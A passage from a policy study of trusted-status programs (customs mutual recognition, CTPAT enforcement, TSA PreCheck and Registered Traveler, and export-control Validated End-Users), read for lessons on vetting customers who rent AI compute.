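EU law requires each member state's customs service to accept authorised economic operator status granted by another. Governments that do not share a customs law have to negotiate a looser arrangement called mutual recognition, in which each agrees to give benefits to companies the other has certified. TSA similarly recognizes other countries' air-cargo rules, but customs recognition applies to individual companies.

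The EU's procedure starts with a comparison on paper of the two programs' rules and how officials apply them. The Commission and customs experts from member states then make joint visits with the other government to see how each side approves companies and what those companies receive. The two sides must also agree on how to exchange and protect data. If the programs are similar enough, the Commission drafts an agreement for the member states to approve.

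After that, the two customs services send each other the names and identification numbers of their members. When a shipment involves a company on the other side's list, customs can give the shipment a lower risk score.

Mutual recognition requires the two sides to exchange the names of their authorised operators. By the end of 2022 the EU had signed agreements with nine countries, including Japan, China and the United Kingdom. The agreement with Andorra dated from 2012 but had never taken effect because the two sides had not exchanged data. The agreement with Canada was waiting for an automatic link.

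### The decision of May 2012

The United States had already made mutual recognition arrangements with New Zealand, Canada, Jordan, Japan and South Korea when it reached one with the EU. The US-EU Joint Customs Cooperation Committee (2012) adopted a decision on 4 May that recognized CTPAT and the EU program as compatible.

The decision excludes some members of both programs. The EU recognizes only companies in CTPAT's second and third tiers, whose members US customs has validated. The United States recognizes AEOs with the security authorization but not those with only the customs-simplification authorization, because that status provides little evidence about whether their cargo is secure.

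Each side sends the other each member's name, address, identification number, status and date of validation or authorization. It also reports when it suspends or revokes a membership. If US customs discovers an irregularity by a Dutch AEO, it must promptly inform its European counterparts, who decide whether the company should keep its status. The auditors later found member states neglecting to inform one another in this way when a branch broke the rules.

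Suppose a Dutch valve maker with the security authorization ships to a buyer in Ohio. Dutch customs has vetted the company, and CBP has received its details. CBP identifies the company in the shipment data and counts its status in the shipment's favor, much as it would for a CTPAT member. The valves may then pass without examination, unless something else raises the shipment's risk score.

The decision does not exempt anyone from inspection. Each customs service promises to treat the other's members comparably to its own, but only "to the extent practicable and possible" and within its own law and policy. Either service can stop giving benefits to particular members but must tell the other promptly. Either side can also end or suspend the whole arrangement, normally with 30 days' written notice. The decision does not make the valve maker a CTPAT member, and it gives companies no rights, so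 the valve maker cannot use it to demand better treatment.

The text contains nothing on who bears the loss if one side wrongly certifies a company and the other inspects less of its cargo as a result. Each government keeps the power to inspect and therefore much of the risk. Compute providers would probably want a clearer answer before relying on a government's vetting, especially if they could face penalties for renting to the wrong customer.

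The longest part of the decision concerns data. Customs may use the information only for agreed purposes, such as supply-chain security and enforcement, and may not pass it to another country without the sender's consent. Companies can ask for corrections to personal data about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2012), the EU's privacy watchdog, issued an opinion on the draft. These rules cover what is essentially a list of company names and numbers, so governments that exchanged information on AI companies' owners and computing projects would presumably need much stricter terms.

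Compatibility can also lapse as the programs change. The 2012 decision covers the two programs as they stood at the time, and later changes may require new joint validations. After CBP updated CTPAT's security criteria, the Commission compared the new criteria with the EU's. But the auditors found that the Commission did not plan or carry out such follow-up systematically, so it could miss changes in a partner's program or learn of them late.

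### What recognition has achieved

The clearest gain is fewer site visits. In July 2012, CTPAT began accepting AEO status as part of its own validation process, so it could skip visits to certified European companies, according to Diaz Trade Law's *CBP now has mutual recognition with EU for C-TPAT* (2012). This helps CBP's small CTPAT staff even if no container moves any faster. The company also prepares for one inspection instead of two.

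Evidence that recognition reduces inspections is much weaker. The auditors found that the Netherlands was again the only country of the five that automatically loaded foreign partners' members into its clearance system. In the others, a certified foreign company had to point out its status and could still face the same restrictions as companies from elsewhere in the EU. European companies reported that partner countries did not always recognize them either. AEOs rated their satisfaction with mutual recognition at an average of 61 percent, compared with 74 percent for easier access to customs simplifications.

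Those scores reflect companies' opinions, and a company may not know why customs did not inspect its container. Inspection records would be better evidence, but only with a comparison between recognized companies and similar companies that lacked the status. GAO had found in 2017 that CBP's data was too unreliable to measure benefits even for CTPAT's own members, and the EU had no common measure to use instead.

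The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies worldwide, has asked governments to guarantee AEOs a minimum set of benefits and make better use of mutual recognition. In November 2025, twenty years after the WCO adopted the Framework, its working group was still discussing studies to measure what the recognition agreements had achieved, according to the WCO's *Towards more inclusive trade* (2025).

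## Smuggling by trusted members, and how status is withdrawn

Lighter inspections make a trusted company attractive to smugglers. Vetting will not keep all of them out, so a trusted-status program also needs a way to notice abuse and withdraw the benefits.

The most detailed evidence comes from CTPAT. Congress told GAO to find out how often members were involved in smuggling and similar offenses, and whether CBP then suspended or removed them. GAO answered in its January 2026 audit, which covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

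### Incidents involving members

CBP calls it a "security incident" when prohibited or harmful goods, or people, enter the supply chain illegally. Its seizure database held about 215,000 incidents for the five years, most involving counterfeit goods or drugs. CTPAT members were involved in about 2,200, or 1 percent, and about half of those involved drugs.

In all, 480 members had at least one incident, which is about 4 percent of the membership. Two-thirds of them had only one.

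| Type of member | Members with an incident | Times they appear in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Air carriers | 31 | 888 |
| Sea carriers | 34 | 654 |
| US customs brokers | 153 | 331 |
| Truckers, US–Canada | 71 | 240 |
| Rail carriers | 22 | 208 |
| Truckers, US–Mexico | 58 | 66 |
| Importers | 49 | 61 |
| All others | 62 | 104 |

The last column adds up to more than 2,200 because one incident can involve several members. Airlines and shipping lines make up less than 1 percent of the membership but account for 60 percent of the appearances. They carry goods for thousands of customers, so even a well-run carrier will sometimes transport contraband.

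The number of incidents involving members roughly quadrupled in fiscal 2024. CBP officials attributed the increase to the program's decision to begin recording chemicals used to make fentanyl and seizures involving small trademark violations. The figures largely support this explanation. Intellectual-property incidents rose from none to 374 in a year, while drug incidents fell from 200 to 99. The increase is therefore poor evidence that members became less honest.

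### Why the 1 percent share proves little

CTPAT members account for 1 percent of incidents but more than half of US imports by value. This comparison may make their record look better than it is, because 81 percent of all the incidents involved express couriers, whose door-to-door parcel deliveries have little in common with members' shipping containers. Excluding the express incidents leaves about 41,000. If these included all the members' incidents, the members' share would be about 5 percent.

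The share also depends on how much of each kind of traffic members carry. CBP recorded 323 incidents on trains, and the members' log lists CTPAT rail carriers 208 times. The counts don't match exactly, since the members' figure for fiscal 2020 is higher than the total. Still, members evidently accounted for a large part of the rail incidents, probably because few railways cross the US border and the big ones belong to the program.

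CBP also finds fewer drugs when it examines fewer containers. Suppose members and non-members each bring in 100,000 containers, and 100 in each group hold drugs. If CBP opened 7 percent of the non-members' containers and 2 percent of the members' at random, it would find drugs in about seven non-member containers and two member containers. Members would appear to smuggle less than a third as often as non-members, although the actual rates were the same. CBP reported a gap in examination rates of about this size for importers in 2007. It chooses most containers for examination by risk rather than at random, so the real distortion could be larger or smaller.

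CBP's log of members' incidents is unreliable, and its count is too low. Headquarters staff search the seizure database every day and enter what they find in a spreadsheet, but they leave out incidents that field offices discover or that members report themselves. CBP keeps those elsewhere as written notes. The program's acting director thought members seldom reported incidents, but CBP had no figures on how often they did.

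Other practices can make the count too high. Staff make a separate entry for each member connected with a seizure, and may do so before anyone has determined which member was at fault. GAO found four entries with the same date, place, drug and quantity, each naming a different member. A trucking company that unknowingly hauled a sealed container could therefore be listed alongside the company that packed it. Many entries also lack basic facts, and 39 percent do not describe what CBP seized.

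Even so, members may well be safer than other companies, since CBP checks their records before admitting them. CBP would need a fair comparison to show this, such as examining random samples of members' and non-members' cargo at the same rate.

### What CBP did about the incidents

Under CBP's guidance, staff were supposed to carry out a "post-incident analysis" whenever an incident involved a member, to establish who was at fault and whether CBP should suspend or remove the company. In five years they completed 35, covering less than 2 percent of the incidents. Officials told GAO that staff did the analyses only when the program's leaders asked for them, and that the written guidance was out of date.

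CBP had no written criteria for deciding which incidents to investigate. Its small staff had good reason to be selective, because a full inquiry into every counterfeit handbag found on an airliner would waste their time. But GAO reviewed the files of five randomly selected members and found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate, with no reason recorded.

One of the five, an air carrier, transported prescription medication that CBP seized in September 2021. Staff noted that they would not analyze the incident. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident occurred the same day. By the end of September, there had been 76 incidents since the reinstatement, and GAO found no sign that CBP had taken further action.

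The carrier may not have been to blame for most of these incidents, since an airline can't open every parcel, and CBP's broader recording probably explains some of the increase in 2024. Even so, CBP's decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the first 38 incidents justified a suspension, the next 76 deserved at least a documented review.

GAO reported that CBP had suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent. This number is also doubtful, because it is a count of enforcement records, and in 30 instances CBP seemed to have recorded the same suspension more than once. If each instance added one extra record, removing the extras would leave 136 actions. In seven other cases a record was missing. Of the 166 records, 59 gave neither the type of incident nor the place. Most of the others concerned drug smuggling and the southwest border. GAO judged the enforcement data too unreliable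 for the statistics it had planned to produce.

Whichever count is right, CBP suspended or removed far more companies than the 35 analyses it conducted. Unless some analyses covered several companies, it must have penalized many members without the formal finding of fault that its guidance required. CBP may therefore have acted too slowly against some members and too hastily against others.

By May 2026, CBP had written criteria for immediate suspension, partial suspension and removal, according to GAO's follow-up. A table now matches types of incident with penalties, and staff can consider mitigating and aggravating factors. CBP also plans to check a random sample of incident entries every quarter, including those from field offices and members. GAO relied on CBP's documents and officials' statements when it closed all six of its recommendations, so it is too early to know whether CBP will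 act faster or more consistently.

### Three ways to abuse trusted status

A criminal firm can apply for trusted status. Much of the vetting concerns past conduct and written procedures, so a front company with a clean record might pass. Criminals could also buy a company that is already a member.

The European Commission's *AEO* (2026), a guidance document on suspicious activity, cites a finding that more than 80 percent of criminal networks in the EU use legal businesses to hide or launder their proceeds. The figure doesn't show how many of those businesses are trusted traders. It is hard to find a clear public case of smugglers setting up a company and getting it certified, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because customs services rarely explain why they expelled a company. US law lets CBP publish the names of members it penalizes for lying, but doesn't require it to.

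An honest member can also have corrupt staff. In June 2019, US authorities found nearly 20 tons of cocaine on the MSC Gayane, a container ship in Philadelphia, and several crew members later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors did not charge the shipping line, MSC, but CBP temporarily suspended its CTPAT membership.

The Commission cites a World Customs Organization report which found that insiders had played a part in 68 percent of detections in maritime cargo. The true share could be higher, because help from insiders probably makes smuggling harder to detect.

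Vetting a company offers limited protection against corrupt insiders, since criminals can bribe or threaten an employee long after the last site visit. The Commission recommends anonymous reporting lines, including some outside the company in case the insider is a manager. Belgium has a reporting line for its seaports, called PortWatch, and customs works with the police to assess the reports. In 2025, Swedish customs gave 142 presentations to about 2,500 partners on how organized criminals use legal companies for smuggling.

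The third method is to use another company's identity. In August 2018, US prosecutors in New York charged 22 people over a scheme to import counterfeit luxury goods from China. They alleged that the smugglers had put the details of legitimate import companies on customs paperwork. It is unclear whether any of those companies belonged to CTPAT, but a member's name would be especially useful to smugglers because it lowers a shipment's risk score. Companies and authorities in Rotterdam have tried to make this kind of theft harder with a closed digital chain for import containers, in which only trusted parties may share the information needed to handle a container.

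These abuses call for different responses. Customs should expel a criminal firm, but a company with a corrupt employee may need only a suspension while it fixes its controls. A company whose identity was stolen is a victim. It needs new credentials, and the officers who rely on its name need to be warned. Officials cannot choose among these responses if the incident log records only that a member was "involved". The same distinctions would apply to compute customers, where the culprit might be a front company, an employee who sells access to an approved account, or a thief with a stolen password.

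### How the law lets authorities withdraw status

The rules for CTPAT are in 6 U.S.C. § 967. TSA has a general procedure for withdrawing the security programs it approves, including those of certified cargo screening facilities. The EU rules below come from the new customs code, as set out in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026). The old code governs withdrawals until the new one applies.

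| | CTPAT | Certified cargo screening facilities | EU authorised economic operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The member's security falls short of a program requirement, or it knowingly gave false or misleading information during validation | Continued operation would be contrary to security and the public interest | The trader no longer meets the conditions or its obligations, or obtained the status with wrong information |
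| Notice | CBP must have procedures that protect members before it revokes benefits, but these may not limit action to protect national security | TSA gives its reasons and allows 15 days for a reply, except in an emergency | Customs gives its reasons and time to reply, with exceptions for security threats and fraud investigations, among others |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days, or 30 days in a case of false information | To the head of TSA within 15 days, then to a federal court | In at least two stages, the second before an independent body |
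| Deadline for a ruling | 180 days | 15 days for TSA's ruling | No fixed number of days, but the procedure must allow prompt correction |
| Effect during the appeal | No rule in the statute | The withdrawal stands unless TSA agrees to pause it | The decision stands unless customs has good reason to think it unlawful or likely to cause irreparable damage |

Under the CTPAT statute, CBP may withdraw a member's benefits, in whole or in part, if it finds that the member's security failed to meet a requirement. A drug seizure alone does not establish this, which is why an investigation matters. If the member knowingly gave false or misleading information during validation, CBP must suspend or expel it for an "appropriate period".

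In practice, the program's director decides on suspensions and removals after hearing from field managers, according to *C-TPAT Violations, Penalties, and the Appeal Process*, an undated guide by the law firm Kaufman & Canoles. The guide says appeals go to CBP headquarters, whereas the statute names the Secretary, who has presumably delegated the task. If so, the agency that suspended the member also hears the appeal. The EU code is stricter on this point because the second stage of an appeal must go before a higher independent body, such as a court.

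The EU code also distinguishes more carefully between kinds of withdrawal. Customs must suspend a trader's status when there may be sufficient grounds to withdraw it but some evidence is still missing. It also suspends a trader that has fallen short but deserves time to correct the problem, and a trader can request suspension if it temporarily can't meet the conditions.

Revocation ends the status from the day the trader receives the decision, though in exceptional cases customs can delay this for up to a year. Annulment cancels the status from the day customs granted it. It applies only if the trader's information was wrong or incomplete, the trader knew or should have known this, and the correct information would have changed the decision.

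Suppose a furniture importer's warehouse manager has been letting smugglers use the loading dock. Customs could suspend the importer's trusted-trader status while it investigates, then restore it once the company has replaced the manager and tightened access. If the company refused to change anything, customs would revoke the status. If customs learned that the company had concealed a director's smuggling conviction when it applied, customs could annul the status, so that in law the company had never been a trusted trader.

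Goods already under a customs procedure when a suspension or revocation takes effect can normally finish that procedure on the old terms. For compute, the comparable case is a customer that loses its status halfway through training a model. Letting the training finish would be fair to an honest customer, but it could also leave a dishonest customer with the finished model.

The code is tougher on "trust and check" traders, who get the lightest treatment. Customs must suspend their status if they take part in fraud connected with their business or customs learns that their imports broke certain other laws, such as those on product safety. These traders must also report changes in ownership, and customs may suspend their status while it reassesses them. This should make it harder for criminals to buy a trusted company and quietly keep its benefits.

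The Commission can order a country to suspend or revoke a trusted-trader status it granted if the country does not respond adequately to a warning from the new EU Customs Authority. This addresses a weakness of the existing system, in which the other 26 countries depend on the country that granted the status to discipline its own traders. Eunews (2026) reports that companies may also face fines of 1 to 6 percent of the value of their imports over the previous 12 months if they repeatedly break the rules.

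### Speed and fairness

How much protection a member needs before it loses its status should depend on how much the loss would harm it. A suspended CTPAT importer can still import, though it faces more inspections and slower border crossings and may lose some customers. It therefore seems reasonable to suspend the company first and hear its side soon afterwards, especially if the evidence points to drug smuggling.

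An independent screening company has more to lose, because other firms pay it to screen their cargo and it can't do so without TSA's certificate. A mistaken withdrawal could ruin it within weeks. TSA's short deadlines help such a company, although 15 days is little time to prepare a defense. By contrast, a CTPAT member might wait six months for a ruling on its appeal, which is a long time if CBP applies the penalty in the meantime. The statute doesn't specify whether the penalty takes effect before the ruling.

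The air carrier's case shows the danger of waiting, but if every incident brought an automatic penalty, companies would learn to keep quiet about contraband in their own warehouses, and customs would lose some of its best information. The European Commission wants traders to be able to report suspicious activity without fear of punishment. CBP could treat prompt reporting as a mitigating factor under its new criteria, and punish concealment more severely than the incident.

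A graduated system seems better than either extreme. After a single counterfeit parcel, CBP might write to the carrier to ask what happened. After repeated incidents, it would partially suspend the carrier and set a deadline for an investigation. Strong evidence that the company itself was smuggling would justify immediate suspension. CBP could require proof that a member had fixed the problem before reinstating it, and then inspect more of its cargo for several months.

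When a company loses its trusted status, everyone who relies on that status also has to find out quickly. CBP has mutual-recognition arrangements that cover 45 countries, so a company it suspends could still get lighter inspections abroad until those countries find out. In the EU, officials are to record suspensions of "Trust and Check" traders in the new customs data hub, but the hub will not be mandatory for all companies and customs services until March 2034.

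## Trusted travelers and private enrollment companies

Governments also give trusted status to individuals. This matters for compute because a scientist or independent programmer may rent chips with no company to certify. TSA PreCheck had more than 20 million active members by August 2024 (TSA, 2024). Members wait in a shorter security line and can leave their belts on and their laptops in their bags.

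### How PreCheck divides the work

Three companies, IDEMIA, Telos and CLEAR, enroll applicants for a fee and send their details and fingerprints to TSA and the FBI. TSA makes the final decision.

TSA checks applicants' details against intelligence, law-enforcement and immigration records, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015). TSA rejects applicants who have a confirmed match in an intelligence database, have been convicted of any of 28 listed offenses, or are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Before rejecting someone over a conviction, TSA sends a letter and gives the applicant 60 days to show that the record is wrong.

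A successful applicant receives a Known Traveler Number to add to airline reservations. Before each flight, a TSA system called Secure Flight compares the passenger's name, birth date and gender with lists of low-risk travelers and with terrorist watch lists. If the passenger qualifies, the boarding pass carries a PreCheck mark, and the officer who scans it relies on that mark.

TSA therefore checks members against the watch lists every time they fly. It can also temporarily or permanently bar people who break certain security rules. New convictions may be harder to catch. In 2015, law and FBI policy generally prevented TSA from repeating criminal checks on airport workers, who were supposed to report their own convictions. TSA was planning a trial of automatic FBI updates at the time.

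As it prepared to add enrollment companies, TSA (2021) explained that applicants' fees pay for the program and that vendors may set different prices. IDEMIA cut its enrollment fee from $85 to $78 in November 2022 and charged $70 for online renewal (TSA, 2022). Membership lasts five years. More recently, *How Much Does TSA PreCheck Cost (And Is It Worth It)?*, from the travel site Islands, gave a range of $76.75 to $209. The top price probably includes another service, since it is far higher than the others.

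Members can renew with any of the three companies, no matter which one enrolled them, because TSA grants the status. TSA also reviews each company's computer systems before letting it enroll anyone. When it awarded new contracts in January 2020, TSA (2020) expected the added companies to start late that year, but CLEAR did not become the third until April 2024.

### When private companies sold the status

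An earlier program, Registered Traveler, gave private companies a larger role. Congress authorized TSA to set up trusted passenger programs in 2001, and the agency tested one at five airports in 2004. In 2005 it began a trial at Orlando with a private partner. That trial grew into Registered Traveler, in which airports and airlines hired companies to sell memberships.

TSA's *Registered Traveler Interoperability Pilot Program* (2008) describes how Registered Traveler worked. The vendor enrolled the traveler, recorded biometric data such as fingerprints, and issued a card. TSA charged $28 to check the traveler against terrorism, law-enforcement and immigration records, and the vendor added its own fee. At the airport, the traveler went to a special lane where a machine matched them to the card.

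The member then went through the same screening as everyone else, so the main benefit of membership was a shorter wait. Vendors had hoped to offer more. One proposed a shoe scanner that would let members keep their shoes on, but TSA tested it and found it less effective than the existing X-ray machines.

The American Association of Airport Executives, a trade association, ran the central database. It passed applicants' data to TSA and tracked revoked cards, so a card bought from one vendor worked at airports that used another.

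Most of the business went to Verified Identity Pass, which sold memberships under the name Clear. Its chief executive, Steven Brill, told Congress that the company was running the program, or was about to, at 11 of the 12 participating airports (*Testimony of Steven Brill*, 2007).

### TSA stops vetting the members

TSA doubted the idea early on. The terrorists who attacked London's transit system in July 2005 were not on a watch list, and TSA worried that someone like them could pass its check and become a registered traveler. In July 2008 it concluded that someone who passed the check could still carry out an attack later, and that members should therefore continue to get ordinary screening.

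TSA also stopped doing the background checks. By then, the program had about 135,000 active members at 19 airports (TSA, 2008). The agency said its assessment largely duplicated the watch-list comparison it already ran on every passenger, and that the rest was not essential to aviation security. It dropped the $28 fee and left the vendors to sell identity verification. A Clear card now showed that the holder was the person who had enrolled, but no longer that the government had checked that person's background.

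The decision was consistent if standard screening was going to continue, because the check then added little. It is harder to reconcile with PreCheck, which TSA introduced in October 2011 to give vetted people lighter screening, because a terrorist with no record could pass that vetting too. TSA accepts some of that risk and tries to limit it with random checks in the PreCheck lanes.

### A missing laptop and a bankrupt vendor

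On 26 July 2008, two days after TSA announced these changes, Verified Identity Pass found that a laptop was missing from San Francisco airport. The laptop held unencrypted records of about 33,000 people who had begun to enroll, although TSA's rules required encryption. The records included addresses, birth dates, and driver's license and passport numbers, and the company did not tell TSA about the lapse, according to The Washington Times (2008).

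TSA stopped the company from enrolling new members, though existing members could still use their cards. The company soon found the laptop at the airport and gave it to TSA to examine. The company encrypted its enrollment computers and paid for an outside audit, and TSA (2008) let enrollment resume on 11 August. The agency promised random audits of Clear and a review of the other vendors.

TSA acted quickly once it knew, but it had to work through the airports because the vendors were the airports' contractors. The arrangement caused more trouble the following summer, when Clear closed at all 18 of its airports without warning on 22 June 2009. Its parent company could not reach an agreement with its creditors, according to Indianapolis International Airport's *Clear registered traveler program ceases operations at Indianapolis International* (2009). By mid-July the other vendors had also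 closed.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Future of the Registered Traveler Program* (2010) records the later argument over why the program failed. Representative Dent, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, blamed TSA for never supporting it. The airport association said membership had become less attractive as TSA removed its benefits. The recession had also reduced air travel, so it is hard to say how much of the failure TSA caused.

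The closure left a defunct company holding personal data on about 165,000 people. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, complained that TSA had "essentially washed its hands" of the matter when the subcommittee first asked about the data. TSA told the airports and airlines to make sure the vendors followed its privacy rules, and it deleted the records in its own system on 1 August. It also ordered the airport association to delete the central database. The association objected that every member would then have to enroll again, and committee leaders asked for the order to be withdrawn. The records still existed at the September hearing.

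In 2010 AlClear bought Clear's assets, including former customers' fingerprints and iris patterns, at auction, according to EPIC's *Busted Biometric Traveler ID May Return to US Airports* (2010). EPIC, a privacy group, had told Congress in 2005 that the federal Privacy Act should cover the program. AlClear revived the service as CLEAR, which now also enrolls people in PreCheck.

The two programs used private companies for similar work but gave them different amounts of control:

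| | Registered Traveler, after July 2008 | PreCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the vendor | The airport or airline | TSA |
| Who checks the applicant's background | Nobody, apart from the watch-list comparison for every passenger | TSA |
| Who issues the credential | The vendor | TSA |
| What the member gets | A special lane and standard screening | A special lane and lighter screening |
| What happens if the vendor closes | The card stops working where that vendor ran the lane | The status should continue, and the member can renew elsewhere |

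CLEAR's own airport service is separate from PreCheck. The company confirms its customers' identities and takes them to the front of the line, so a mistake can send someone to the checkpoint under another person's name. According to news reports in 2023, at least one traveler had passed CLEAR's check under a false identity, and TSA wanted more of the company's customers to show identification to TSA officers. TSA does not appear to have published its findings, so it is unclear how common such failures were.

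### PreCheck for people who never applied

PreCheck's most serious documented problem arose inside TSA. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Security Enhancements Needed to the Pre✓® Initiative* (2015) reports that Congress had told the agency to certify by the end of 2013 that a quarter of passengers were eligible for faster screening, and to plan for half by the end of 2014. Too few people had enrolled to meet these targets.

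Inspector General Roth (2015) told the Senate in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* that TSA had expanded PreCheck in four ways. It admitted people already vetted by other government programs, and it took applications from the public. Roth considered both approaches sound. But TSA also used computer rules to select supposedly low-risk passengers from their flight data, and it sent some ordinary passengers to PreCheck lanes at busy times without assessing their risk. By June 2015, nearly half of all passengers were getting faster screening.

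One case showed how the computer rules could fail. In June 2014 a TSA officer recognized a passenger from news coverage as a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had served years in prison, with convictions that included murder and explosives offenses. The passenger had never applied to PreCheck, and TSA would have rejected an application, but Secure Flight had put the PreCheck mark on the boarding pass. The officer told his supervisor, who instructed him to let the passenger through.

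The inspector general wanted TSA to reserve PreCheck for people it had vetted. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law-enforcement agencies would have put this passenger on a watch list if they had considered the person a danger to aviation. The inspector general replied that being absent from the watch lists doesn't necessarily make a passenger low-risk. The inspector general's argument is better, since TSA's own rules would have permanently barred the same person from membership. TSA did agree to clarify when officers could send a PreCheck passenger to the standard line.

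The case shows that an agency under pressure to speed more people through screening may give them the benefits of trusted status without the vetting. A compute program could face the same pressure if its sponsors judged it by how many customers it approved. The case does not show how often travelers received these benefits without vetting. TSA deletes Secure Flight's results within seven days of travel, so investigators could not see the system's full record for this passenger.

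### What this model would offer for compute

Suppose a biologist wants to rent 500 chips, split between two providers. Under a program like PreCheck, she would take her passport to an enrollment office, give her fingerprints and pay a fee. A government agency would check its records and issue her a number. Each provider would look up the number and learn only that her status was valid.

She would enroll once, and neither the enrollment company nor the providers would need to see the government's records. An agency could therefore use intelligence that it would never share with a cloud company. Several enrollment companies could compete on price and location, and she would keep her status if one failed. These companies would still hold sensitive information about her, so their contracts should specify who must delete it, and when, if the company closes.

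The agency might not have all the relevant records either. In 2015 the inspector general identified 73 people with possible links to terrorism whom TSA had cleared to work in secure areas of airports. TSA had not received some of the information because of the rules on sharing watch-list data. Foreign customers would be even harder to check. PreCheck accepts only citizens and permanent residents, about whom the government is likely to hold some records, while export controls on compute mainly concern people and companies abroad. For many of them, a search that finds nothing would be only weak evidence that they are low-risk.

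Delays could also weaken the vetting. TSA once used private vendors to relay airport workers' details and fingerprints for background checks, but it planned the project badly, and a backlog built up. TSA then temporarily let airports issue badges before the checks were done, and at least five airports gave badges to people with criminal records. Customers waiting to start a training run would probably press for a similar shortcut.

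A compute customer's pre-verified status would also depend on the government staying open. Swenson (2026), in *TSA says PreCheck is still operational*, reports that during a shutdown in February 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security said PreCheck was suspended, and TSA then said it was still running. Travelers can use the ordinary line if PreCheck is suspended, but a compute customer might have to wait weeks for a provider to do its own checks.

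A background check would reveal even less about the biologist's intentions. Someone who plans to train a model for cyber-espionage may have no convictions, and most of what makes a person dangerous on an aircraft has little to do with computing. PreCheck can work without knowing a traveler's intentions because every member still goes through a checkpoint. A provider that opened a large account based on a background check would need its own later check.

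PreCheck also requires the member to appear in person with identification that matches the boarding pass. The biologist could give her login to a colleague overseas, and her number would still show as valid. A provider could require a face scan at each login, but this would not reveal whether she was running the job for someone else.

Vetting individuals may therefore be most useful inside companies. TSA already checks the staff who screen cargo at certified facilities, and a compute program could likewise check the few employees who can start large training runs or create new accounts. Officials, or private validators of the kind US customs tried in China, would need to examine the company's ownership and security separately.

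## Validated End-Users in export control

BIS created the Validated End-User (VEU) program in June 2007 so that American exporters could ship certain controlled goods to vetted factories in China without seeking a license for each shipment. Vetting these factories was harder than vetting travelers at home because the United States was also trying to keep useful technology from the Chinese military. BIS later made India eligible, and in 2024 it extended the program to cover AI chips for data centers.

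### How a factory became validated

An individual export license covers one exporter's dealings with one recipient, so a second American company that wants to sell to the same recipient needs its own license. Validated End-User (VEU) status belongs to the recipient, and any exporter can rely on it.

A factory seeking validated end-user status, or an exporter acting for it, applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) lists the information required, including the factory's ownership, the address of each site that would use the goods, and the controlled items it wanted. BIS approved only items that suited the business, so a chemical plant could not use the status to buy chipmaking machines. By law, items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons still needed a license.

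According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), BIS then checked the applicant's compliance record, any adverse enforcement information, whether the items fitted the stated use, and what the intelligence agencies knew about the parties. The application next went to the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The committee had 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Its vote had to be unanimous to approve a factory or add items to the factory's list, but a simple majority could revoke the status.

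BIS published a list of approved companies, which exporters consulted. Each company had to certify that it would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes. BIS could add conditions, such as limits on the kind of chips the company could make with the equipment.

| | Individual license | VEU status in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The exporter | The factory |
| Duration | Generally two years | Until the committee revokes it |
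| Records | The exporter keeps them for five years | The exporter and the factory both keep them |
| Later checks | Visits to some recipients to confirm where the goods are and how they are used | A review of every factory twice a year, and site visits if the committee wants them |

Companies that sent American goods on from a third country also had to report their shipments twice a year.

One commenter on the draft rule proposed a "gold card" for exporters instead. It would have let a trusted exporter sell a fixed range of products to any qualified Chinese customer. BIS refused because it wanted the government to decide which customers were qualified. Governments would face the same choice with compute. They could certify the cloud provider and let it pick its customers, or certify the customers directly.

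### The first five companies

BIS approved five companies as Validated End-Users in October 2007. They accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed exports to China in 2006. Three could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). A fourth, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, made aircraft components. The committee did not visit any of the five before they were approved, because its members already knew them from years of license applications.

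In January 2008 the Wisconsin Project, a research group that opposes weapons proliferation, argued that two of the five validated end-users, Hua Hong NEC and BHA, did not meet the program's criteria. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned maker of military and consumer electronics, held a majority of Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies. The State Department had punished another China Electronics subsidiary in 2006 for proliferation to Iran or Syria. BHA's owners included the American firms Boeing and Hexcel and AVIC I, a Chinese state company that built fighters and bombers. AVIC I's trading arm was under US sanctions at the time.

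The Wisconsin Project feared that the approved companies would import American goods freely and pass them to their military affiliates. It wanted Commerce to suspend the program until GAO had investigated. Representative Edward Markey also asked Commerce in a letter whether the program had unwisely loosened controls, according to Export Law Blog.

The group's evidence concerned the companies' owners and affiliates and did not show that either factory had diverted anything. Moving the goods to a sister company would have broken the terms of the status. But those terms protected against diversion only if someone could check compliance, and an owner with military customers has a motive and an easy route for diversion. The group therefore seems right to criticize the vetting, which was supposed to find companies engaged only in civilian work.

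SMIC was not one of the two companies the group singled out. In December 2020, Commerce cited evidence of SMIC's links to China's military industry and put it on the Entity List, which names companies that need special licenses for American goods. The committee may still have judged SMIC correctly in 2007, since a company can change a lot in thirteen years. A status with no expiry date relies heavily on later reviews to detect such changes.

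### Whether American officials could inspect the factories

Every validated company had agreed to admit American inspectors, but the Chinese government had not agreed to the inspections. In the same month that BIS approved the first five companies, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export-control inspections without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments agreed on terms.

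GAO examined the problem from October 2007 to September 2008 as part of a wider audit of chipmaking exports. It interviewed officials in the United States and China and visited the three companies that could receive chipmaking equipment. The two governments had signed an understanding on inspections in 2004, but it covered only goods for which the Chinese ministry had issued an End-User Statement, a document confirming who would use them. BIS had designed the VEU program not to require these statements, but in April 2008 it asked the five companies to obtain them voluntarily, which brought back some of the delay the program was supposed to remove.

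BIS also had no settled procedure for the visits. Ten months after the program began, it circulated draft rules for choosing which companies to visit, but the other agencies had not agreed to them as of September 2008. The American export-control officer in Beijing told GAO she did not know of any procedures for carrying out a visit. Commerce had asked to make one visit under the 2004 understanding, then agreed with the Chinese ministry to postpone it.

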